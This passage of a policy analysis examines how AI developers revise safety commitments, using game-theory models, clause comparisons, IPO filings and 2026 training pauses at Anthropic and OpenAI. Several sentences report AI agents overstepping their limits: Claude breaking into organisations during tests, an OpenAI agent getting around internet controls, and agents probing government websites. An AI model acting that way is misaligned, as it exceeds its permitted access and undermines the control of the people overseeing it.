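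Countries in serious trouble are more likely to need such loans, so some of these twenty might have done badly under any programme. Their results also don't show how many conditions they met, since a country can carry out its whole programme and still be hurt by a war or a fall in export prices. But a single crisis cannot easily explain why lenders kept returning to the same countries for two decades. Most of these countries should have stopped needing loans if the conditions had worked, and those that ignored the conditions should have stopped getting loans if lenders had enforced them strictly.

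## When should a developer be free to change its commitment?

AI developers write rules for models that nobody has built, so they must decide how free they should be to change those rules later. A developer that binds itself tightly may have to follow a rule that turns out to be useless, as OpenAI did for sixteen months with the grading method it later called flawed. But if the developer can change a rule whenever it likes, nobody has much reason to rely on that rule. Lenders face the same choice when they attach conditions to loans. Borrowers will soon ignore conditions that a lender waives whenever they become awkward, but insisting on a tax reform in the month after an earthquake does harm and gains little.

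### A rule that gives way at a price

Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, worked out a compromise for central banks. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once employers and workers have agreed on wages, it is tempted to allow more inflation to raise employment. It can protect itself by handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little in a severe slump. In Lohmann's model the government therefore keeps the power to overrule the banker, at a fixed penalty to itself. The penalty is large enough that the banker decides alone in ordinary times. When conditions are extreme enough that the government would accept the penalty, the banker anticipates this and gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

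The same idea can apply to an AI developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer promises to hold back new models until its safeguards are ready, and the question of whether to hold one back comes up ten times. Each time outsiders can count on it to hold back, it gains 5 in goodwill. It loses 3 by holding back on nine of the occasions and 40 on the tenth, perhaps because hospitals urgently need the model to fix software that is under attack. Everyone can tell the two kinds of occasion apart. The developer can override its promise, but it loses a fixed amount each time it does.

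| Cost of overriding | Nine ordinary occasions | The extreme occasion | Total value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Releases | Releases | 0 |
| 2 | Releases | Releases | −20 |
| 4 | Holds back | Releases | 14 |
| 10 | Holds back | Releases | 8 |
| 50 | Holds back | Holds back | −17 |

The promise works if the penalty for overriding it is more than 3 and less than 40. If the penalty is below 3, the developer overrides every time, and outsiders foresee this, so the promise earns no goodwill. If it is above 40, the developer keeps its word even when doing so is a mistake. The best penalty is just above the ordinary temptation to override, which leaves little margin if that temptation grows. If it rises from 3 to 12, for example, a penalty of 10 no longer stops the developer from overriding.

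This kind of exit has to be reserved for rare events. If the same problem arises at every other release, the developer will either incur the penalty repeatedly or stop making the promise.

Lohmann's model also gives a reason for caution when a company has never overridden its safety commitment. In the model, the government never overrules the banker because the banker gives way first. A safety officer who expects the chief executive to overrule an inconvenient finding might likewise soften it, and outsiders would see a company that had never used its power to override.

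### How strict a promise to make

Lohmann assumes that everyone knows how much an override would hurt whoever makes it, but outsiders seldom know this about a company. *Rules without Commitment* (Alessandro Dovis and Rishabh Kirpalani, 2021) asks how strict a rule should be when nobody knows whether its maker will follow it. In the paper's model, some policymakers always keep the rule and others keep it only when that suits them. People learn which kind they face by watching what the policymaker does.

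Suppose a developer could promise to delay risky models by either twelve weeks or four. A reliable developer would keep either promise, but an opportunist would keep only the four-week one, to protect its reputation. If outsiders think the developer has a 25 percent chance of being reliable, they should expect an average delay of three weeks from the longer promise and four from the shorter one. Breaking the longer promise also exposes the opportunist, which then has no reputation to protect and no reason to hold back. At a 60 percent chance of reliability, the average delay from the longer promise would be more than seven weeks, though breaking it would still expose an opportunist.

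Dovis and Kirpalani found that in a wide range of settings it is better to leave people unsure whether a policymaker is an opportunist. Unless the policymaker starts with a high reputation, the best rule is the strictest one that even an opportunist would keep. This supports modest promises over grand ones, but a promise can also be too modest, as a one-week delay would be in this example, because it would waste three more weeks that any developer would have been willing to give.

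### What Anthropic's current clauses allow

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic lets its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must record what changed and publish the new text by the day it takes effect. As in 2023, it does not have to give advance notice.

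Notice also depends on whether readers can find the change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that Anthropic discussed the dropped level-4 promise in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history page.

The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are easier to change. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken them merely because they are out of reach, but a company that is failing to reach a goal can usually find another reason to drop it, such as a more urgent project. The main protection is disclosure. Anthropic keeps old roadmaps online, and its Risk Reports must list changes to the goals and any it missed.

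Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it judges that AI systems like its own put the world at high risk and defends going ahead partly by pointing to the danger that rivals already pose. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this comparison affected its decision, explain the benefits of continuing, and say what it did to alert the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The Trust can therefore block the report, but it can't block a revision that would remove this veto.

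The timing limits what the veto can do. In a follow-up post on version 3.0, thezvi objected that Anthropic had no required check before a release, since Risk Reports appear every three to six months and new models come out more often. That objection is slightly overstated, because the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant releases, and Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. But neither step requires a vote by the board or the Trust.

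The competitor clauses, in Appendix A of the policy, cover three scenarios. In one, Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and must delay development and release until it can. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

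In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then reduce risk overall by at least as much as those competitors do, and delay until it does.

In the remaining scenario, a competitor has a single safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

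A "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. After its November finding about future models, Anthropic may well have been about to develop one. Even then, the duty to delay would have applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that nobody else was close to developing one.

### What happens when a rival is careless

Suppose a rival releases a model as capable as Anthropic's best, with no safeguards. None of the three scenarios would then require Anthropic to delay, because it is not in the lead, its competitors are not all careful, and this rival has no better safeguard to copy. Anthropic has a duty to delay until it matches its competitors only if all of them are careful, so one careless company removes that duty. Anthropic would still owe the measures it promised regardless of competitors, such as its existing protections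 against its models helping with biological weapons. But it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not deliver them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its safeguards in this situation only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has such a model without comparable safeguards, judges that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

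These conditions make the exit harder to use, as Lohmann recommends, but two of them are weaker than they look. If the rival has no safeguards, OpenAI needs only a single filter for its safeguards to be stronger. And each company's addition to the risk can look small. Suppose the rival's model raises the yearly chance of a large attack from 1 percent to 3 percent, and OpenAI's would add another 0.1 points. OpenAI might reasonably say that this doesn't meaningfully increase the risk. If five more developers each add 0.1 points and reason the same way, the chance reaches 3.6 percent.

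Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In that passage, it did not promise to confirm what a rival had done, to announce that it was lowering its standards, or to remain more careful than the least careful company.

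| Text | What the developer may do after the rival's release | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency | Consult governments |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Lower its safeguards if the rival poses a serious risk and its own addition would be small | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Go ahead without the safeguards it recommends for the industry | Keep its own plans; get board and Trust approval if the rival's danger is a major part of its case |
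| OpenAI, version 2 | Lower its safeguards | Confirm the facts, add no meaningful risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Decline to adopt its protocols | None stated in the clause |

Versions 2 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy both let it continue after a rival's careless release, so this test makes them look similar. Williams and Freund point out that the important difference is the starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker duties and takes on stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the weaker duties then apply instead of the stronger ones. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

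### Would a lone pause only help careless developers?

The main argument for version 3.0 was that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. When the policy changed, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that halting training would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Nine months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He also argued that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, although he accepted that leading speeds up the field.

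thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain, because competitors who follow Anthropic's safety practices also follow its pace, and its practices are still far from adequate. Whether he is right depends on how much safer those practices make the models, which neither essay can settle.

Even if pausing alone would give rivals the lead, that would support only part of Anthropic's change. Withholding a model prevents little harm when a rival has already released a similarly dangerous one, and version 2 already released Anthropic from its commitment in that case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic is now also willing to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, when the risk it adds may be large. The policy's scenario for when Anthropic is in the lead limits this only if Anthropic has clear evidence that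 no other developer is close.

The length of the pause also matters, because a company that is six months ahead can stop for six weeks and still lead. Anthropic held back on its own in late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

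Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay, and that the delay had allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. He did not say how serious they were. Still, his account counts against the claim that a developer that holds back will lose its ability to do safety work. It is weaker evidence about a pause of a year or more, which the old duties might have required. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic waited only 14, which also shows how competition limits what it will do alone.

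Williams and Freund set out three choices that Anthropic had in February. It could keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exit, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about limits is better than a promise the company won't follow. Dovis and Kirpalani's reasoning supports that view, but it also suggests a fourth choice, which was to reduce the pledge to one Anthropic would keep. The company could have promised a delay of several weeks whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models. It later made such a delay voluntarily. Williams and Freund suggest other promises it could have kept, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and a board vote before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

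They also think a pause could have been a credible warning that moved governments and rivals to act, whereas a report in which a developer admits to high risk but defends its release would not have the same effect. The ambiguity of the evidence Anthropic described is a reasonable answer, at least for 2026, because a pause based on weak evidence might have persuaded nobody.

### Did strict duties distort the safety work?

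Another argument for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had felt pressure to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold that might force a pause. The old duties would have affected the company's plans as well as its measurements, because staff could not sensibly schedule work on safeguards they saw no way to build.

Later events give this argument some support. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, when doing so did not oblige it to stop. The corresponding finding under version 2.2 would have called for safeguards that Anthropic thought it might be unable to build alone, giving it more reason to wait for better evidence.

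But removing the penalty left other reasons to sound reassuring. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The need to keep some figures secret may explain part of the difference, though a company about to sell shares also has other reasons to choose its words carefully.

Strict duties had good effects too. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says it could meet the level-3 standard at a reasonable cost. A strict duty seems to have helped when the target was difficult but achievable, and to have caused trouble when nobody knew how to meet it. This is a reason to replace the unachievable duties with achievable ones. Anthropic chose achievable targets for its roadmap, but made them goals rather than strict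 duties.

thezvi reports a harsher reply, made by a commenter called aysja. If Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure its models honestly when the answer might require a pause, then the experiment in self-government has failed, and weakening the consequences does not repair it. Another remedy would have been to keep the consequence and let someone else do the measuring.

Critics can also point out that Anthropic made the change two weeks after saying that one of its research thresholds was becoming hard to rule out. It wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The duty was therefore about to become burdensome. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Honest revisions will also tend to come late, because a company has little reason to look for faults in a rule until it has to work out how to comply.

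### Was revision always allowed?

Anthropic's defenders can say that it broke no promise, because it had always been free to revise the policy, and the policy's text supports them. Every version allowed changes with the board's approval, and version 2 also let Anthropic relax its commitments if rivals were careless.

But instead of using that exit, Anthropic used its general power to revise its commitments, which did not depend on a rival's actions. To use the exit, it would have had to wait for a rival to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

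People also rely on more than the text. Williams and Freund note that version 2's exit was in a footnote, that many people took the pledge to be binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. thezvi writes that people made important decisions because of the pledge. Amodei writes in his essay that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He doesn't say how many joined because of the pledge to pause. But if some did, Anthropic received part of the promise's benefit in 2023 and 2024 and withdrew it in 2026, after those people had changed jobs.

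A developer that reserves the right to revise a commitment still owes something to the people who relied on it, and they may trust its next commitment less if it changes this one. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it. He also thinks people should hold the company to account for breaking promises. Without some penalty, any developer could gain goodwill from an ambitious pledge and drop the pledge before it became burdensome.

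Williams and Freund were less troubled than others when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because they had never thought it likely that the company would do so. An outsider who had already given the pledge no weight had no trust to lose, and learned that the company would admit the pledge could not be relied on.

### What an exit does to the next agreement

Withdrawing a commitment may do its most lasting harm to future agreements. Suppose two developers would each gain 10 if both paused, while one that paused alone would lose 15. If neither pauses, both get nothing. Each will pause only if it thinks the other is at least 60 percent likely to do so. Both will pause if they each start with an estimate of 70 percent, but if a withdrawn promise lowers those estimates to 50 percent, neither will, although both would still prefer to pause together.

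thezvi argues that version 3.0 did this kind of damage, both between companies and between companies and governments. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports in return.

Since February, xAI has replaced its numerical limit on lying with a promise to judge whether risks are acceptable, while Meta and OpenAI have added to their commitments. None of these changes can be traced to Anthropic's change. Some cooperation also remained possible after Anthropic's exit. Amodei reports that after Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a White House accord proposed similar steps for the industry. But the accord asks companies to let others look at their work, which requires much less trust in competitors than a joint pause.

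Small, reliable promises could also raise the two developers' estimates of each other. This is the best argument for honest revision, but it holds only if other developers believe the company will keep its new promises, even though they have just watched it withdraw the old one.

### Could outsiders tell learning from convenience?

A revision reflects learning if it is based on something the developer did not know when it wrote the rule, and if that discovery would justify the change even when the change costs the developer money. If the main new fact is that the rule has become expensive, the developer is revising it for convenience.

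Version 3.0 contains some of both. Anthropic learned how ambiguous its biology results would be, which justified new thresholds and a different kind of evidence but was a weaker reason to give up the duty to hold back. The argument about rivals was a stronger reason, but it was not new. Karnofsky's 2024 primer had already included a sample clause for it, and so had version 2 of Anthropic's policy. Since then, regulation had come to look more distant, and Anthropic looked closer to having to hold back.

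Whether a developer tends to loosen or tighten its commitments gives outsiders some evidence about why it revises them. Suppose outsiders start out 80 percent sure that a developer revises only when it learns something. They expect such a developer to tighten its rules as often as it loosens them, and one that revises for convenience to always loosen them. After one loosening they should be 67 percent sure, and after three in a row only 33 percent. But a developer can make its record look more balanced by adding duties that require nothing new of it, so observers should count only the changes that affect what it may build or release. Such changes are few, and even a developer that revises only when it learns something may find that several of its early rules were too strict.

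A better revision clause could make the two kinds of change easier to tell apart. A developer could promise that any loosening will apply only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change, while any tightening applies at once. A developer that had learned something general about testing would lose little by waiting for the next model, but one that wanted to release a finished model couldn't use the looser commitment to do so. Such a rule would sometimes delay a good change, so it would need an exception for emergencies, with some penalty for using it. None of the clauses compared here contains this delay.

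Even then, outsiders would often have to judge reasons that rest on private evidence. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data when it examined how fast the company was improving its models, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to combine it. When Anthropic changes a threshold because of evidence like that, even a reviewer who has seen all of it may be unable to tell whether the company learned something or found the old threshold inconvenient, and people who see only the changelog have much less evidence to judge by.

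## Does large-scale deployment weaken the incentive to hold back?

A developer that revises a promise for convenience usually does so because holding back now means giving up a lot, and it gives up more as its business grows. But a larger developer also has more customers, staff and investors who could lose trust in it, so growth alone does not determine whether it will keep its word.

### Growth with and without lock-in

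In the earlier reputation example, others notice half of all breaches, and the company loses 10 a year after a breach they notice. It will forgo a gain of up to 45 to keep a promise, so it keeps one that it could break for a gain of 40, but only by a small margin.

Suppose the company then doubles in size, and breaking the promise would bring in 80. If lost trust would also cost it twice as much, the bound rises to 90 and the company keeps its promise. But some of the new customers may find it hard to leave because they have built software around the product, trained their staff on it or signed long contracts. Economists call this lock-in. If none of the new customers can leave, a breach still costs only 10 a year, the bound stays at 45, and the company breaks its promise.

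| Situation | Gain from a breach | Yearly loss if others notice | Largest gain it turns down | Keeps its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 40 | 10 | 45 | Yes |
| After growth, everyone can leave | 80 | 20 | 90 | Yes |
| Half of the new customers can leave | 80 | 15 | 67.5 | No |
| None of the new customers can leave | 80 | 10 | 45 | No |
| Half of the old customers cannot leave either | 80 | 5 | 22.5 | No |

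On these numbers, the company keeps its promise only if at least 78 percent of the new business could leave. Large companies usually attract closer scrutiny, which can make up for some lock-in. With a yearly loss of 10, the company would still turn down 80 if others noticed at least 89 percent of breaches. In the last row, it would break its promise even if others were certain to notice.

### Who can see a lapse and leave?

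Anthropic's existing customers have mostly been spending more. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's at about 900 percent in September 2026, or nine times as much. That could reflect satisfaction, dependence or both. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated in June that businesses supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. It scored that revenue highly, partly because business customers are under contract and so less likely to leave than consumers, who stay only out of habit. That stability appeals to investors, but it also means the company would lose less revenue if it lapsed on a safety commitment.

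Customers can still move their new spending elsewhere. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45 percent in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards, and attributes this mainly to unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. His explanations concern quality, data retention and the time of year, not Anthropic's disclosure that July that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that customers punish a weak product faster than a safety failure.

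Keeping a safety commitment can even lose a developer some customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said rivals sometimes win business by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are.

Staff see far more than customers do. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day. But Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by then, so a single departure does it little harm unless others follow. Leaving can also cost staff money. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested, and colleagues who are waiting for theirs to vest are somewhat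 locked in too.

Ordinary shareholders have been able to sell their shares since Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, but they cannot replace its leaders. According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. These arrangements make it harder for shareholders to force a risky release or to punish the company for one.

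### Computing contracts as a kind of debt

Parts of the research on sovereign debt described earlier also apply to AI companies, although none of it is about them. A developer that has grown quickly owes other people a lot of money, and it needs to keep releasing models to pay them.

The most literal of these obligations are contracts for computing power. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". An arrangement with SpaceXAI will cost another $3.1 billion or so a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's total contractual obligations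 at $895.4 billion, and Anthropic estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

Such contracts raise the cost of holding back. Suppose that releasing a model would bring in 50, and that the computing power to run it costs 40. A developer that rents by the day loses only 10 by holding the model back, because it saves the 40. A developer that must pay the 40 either way loses the full 50, which is above the bound of 45. If it can instead use the machines for safety research or older models, and that use is worth 15, its loss falls to 35 and it again has an incentive to keep its safety promise.

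NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes the same mismatch in the filing. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its finances and make it more likely to default. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. If none of its costs had fallen, about ten days without sales would have wiped out the quarter's adjusted profit.

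Shareholders' expectations are a looser obligation. In its report on Anthropic's delay, Scripps News put the company's market value at around $1.3 trillion, about 37 times its revenue for the year to September. People who buy at that price expect revenue to keep growing fast, but unlike a cloud provider with an unpaid bill, they have no claim on the company if it doesn't. Still, a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to recruit people who are partly paid in shares.

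A developer also takes on an obligation to its users. When a bank or a hospital has built its work around a model, withdrawing the model does damage, and the developer can truthfully cite that damage as a reason to keep it running. Anthropic accepted this as early as 2023, when it planned to keep serving existing customers during a pause. This reason grows stronger as more people depend on the model, whether or not the model is safe.

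### Where the comparison with debt fails

A developer that holds back, like a government that reforms under debt overhang, bears the burden while most of the benefit goes to others. A government's creditors can agree to reduce its debt, but the people who benefit when a developer holds back are those an attack or accident would have harmed, and most of them have no contract with the developer.

Suppose holding back costs a developer 50 and spares the public harm worth 200. If the public paid the developer 60 to hold back, both would be better off, but millions of possible victims cannot negotiate such a payment. The parties that do have contracts with the developer mostly want more deployment, because cloud providers then sell more computing power and shareholders earn more. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the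 filing covers little of the risk to everybody else. This is unsurprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but no other document gives outsiders a part in the negotiation.

Creditors can write down a debt, but no one can reduce these obligations in the same way. A cloud provider could release Anthropic from part of a contract, but it would lose revenue and help a company that competes with its own models. No one can release Anthropic from the growth its shareholders expect or from a hospital's dependence on it. A fall in the share price does lower what new buyers expect, but Anthropic's computing bills stayed the same when its value dropped by about a third from the $2 trillion it reached on its first day of trading.

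Anthropic is also much richer than a government on the edge of default. At the end of June 2026, before it sold shares to the public, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would have covered its adjusted costs at the third-quarter level for more than two years without any revenue. Those costs are about to rise steeply, and its total obligations are nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments. But for now, a pause of some weeks would hurt its growth and its position against rivals without threatening its survival. Debt weakens a borrower's incentives most when default is likely, and that does not seem to be true of Anthropic yet.

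### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic had to set out the risks of both carelessness and caution in its IPO prospectus. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though the length proves little because companies that sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of.

Anthropic warned that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its finances. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and sweeping regulation. This shared blame, described earlier, gives Anthropic a reason to care how its rivals behave.

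Anthropic told investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It had recently put off training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

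thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The business plan, on this reading, is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at that. The conclusion goes slightly too far, since the same filing disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone. But it fits an offer that Anthropic had made in June. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company proposed to pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same.

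### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic kept a promise to limit how Claude could be used, despite pressure from the US Defense Department, which had given it a contract worth up to $200 million. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Amodei answered that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

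On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement contained similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The dispute still mattered to investors that autumn. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) includes the Pentagon among the business risks it highlights from the company's filing.

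Anthropic's sales do not seem to have suffered much. According to the filing, its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. The military contract was worth about 1 percent of its revenue for that half-year. The threat to its other customers was larger, but Anthropic could not have known in February how far the government would go.

Although the limits on military use were not a staged commitment, the case shows a weakness in the simple reputation condition, which assumes that a developer loses trust when it breaks a promise. Here one audience punished the company for keeping its promise, while others, such as its staff, might have punished it if it had given way.

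Anthropic replaced its duty to pause in the same week, on 24 February. itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that the company had raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. The reputation condition can explain both this decision and the refusal of the Pentagon's demands, though the two look inconsistent. Everyone could see whether Anthropic gave the Pentagon what it wanted, and the contract was small. A pause would have cost far more, and outsiders could hardly have told whether a model had crossed the threshold that required it. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone could also explain both decisions, since a refusal keeps its own models out of certain uses whatever rivals do. Because both explanations predict the same decisions, the episode doesn't favour either.

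### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back several times in August and September 2026. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. By 25 September it had paused again, this time also stopping all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and use that involved tools. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India, relaying OpenAI's report, traced the September pause to an agent that got around internet controls on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

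On 28 September, news came that OpenAI had halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although it restricted access at first. A month later, thezvi judged that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI's next versions appeared. The delay therefore probably reduced OpenAI's sales, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

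OpenAI still had strong commercial reasons to stop. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a model that breaks into other companies exposes its maker to lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI may also have been keeping a commitment when it paused in August, because Astra seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But a company with no framework might have done the same after an incident of that size.

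### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had already held back its first Mythos-class models that year. It had them in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners had access. Amodei wrote in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. That month Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, which fits his claim that the lead was short and valuable. Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety. He was replying to a critic, so the list is a defence and omits any decisions that put revenue ahead of safety.

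On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in its debut, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model until January, or longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

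Anthropic kept selling its current models and continued smaller internal research projects during the delay, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that the halt to general release applied to some frontier models, until Anthropic had better systems for detecting misuse. Anthropic had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

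The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WSOC-TV. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint. Anthropic had disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its prospectus, so buyers had known about much of the cost since October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, adds that the index company MSCI was including the stock in its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Newly listed shares also swing widely in price. At most, the rise shows that the announcement did not alarm investors enough to outweigh everything else that moved the shares that day.

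OpenAI published its call for limits on superintelligence on the same day. The statement contained no timeline, so it did not commit OpenAI to a delay of its own.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew its original schedule and only the company will decide when its security is good enough. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This reasoning is sensible, and it gives outsiders more reason to trust the October disclosure than the November essay.

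### Reputation, regulation, conviction or technical need?

Technical need explains OpenAI's pauses best. Its agents had broken out of their limits more than once, and GPT-6.1 Astra had a fault that customers would have noticed. Need also explains part of Anthropic's conduct. Better protection for model weights keeps out commercial spies as well as terrorists, so Anthropic would have wanted it even with no interest in safety. Need explains less about the 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, because Anthropic announced the wait as an experiment, not as a fix for a known fault.

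Fear of regulation is a plausible motive for both companies. Anthropic told investors that an incident could bring sweeping new rules, and a developer that appears careful may hope for milder ones. Tech Trenches suspects a competitive motive instead, since a company with $81 billion in new money can afford rules that would burden smaller rivals. But neither motive explains the Pentagon dispute. A company acting mainly from fear of Washington would have given way, whereas Anthropic defied the government that would write the rules and lost the government's business.

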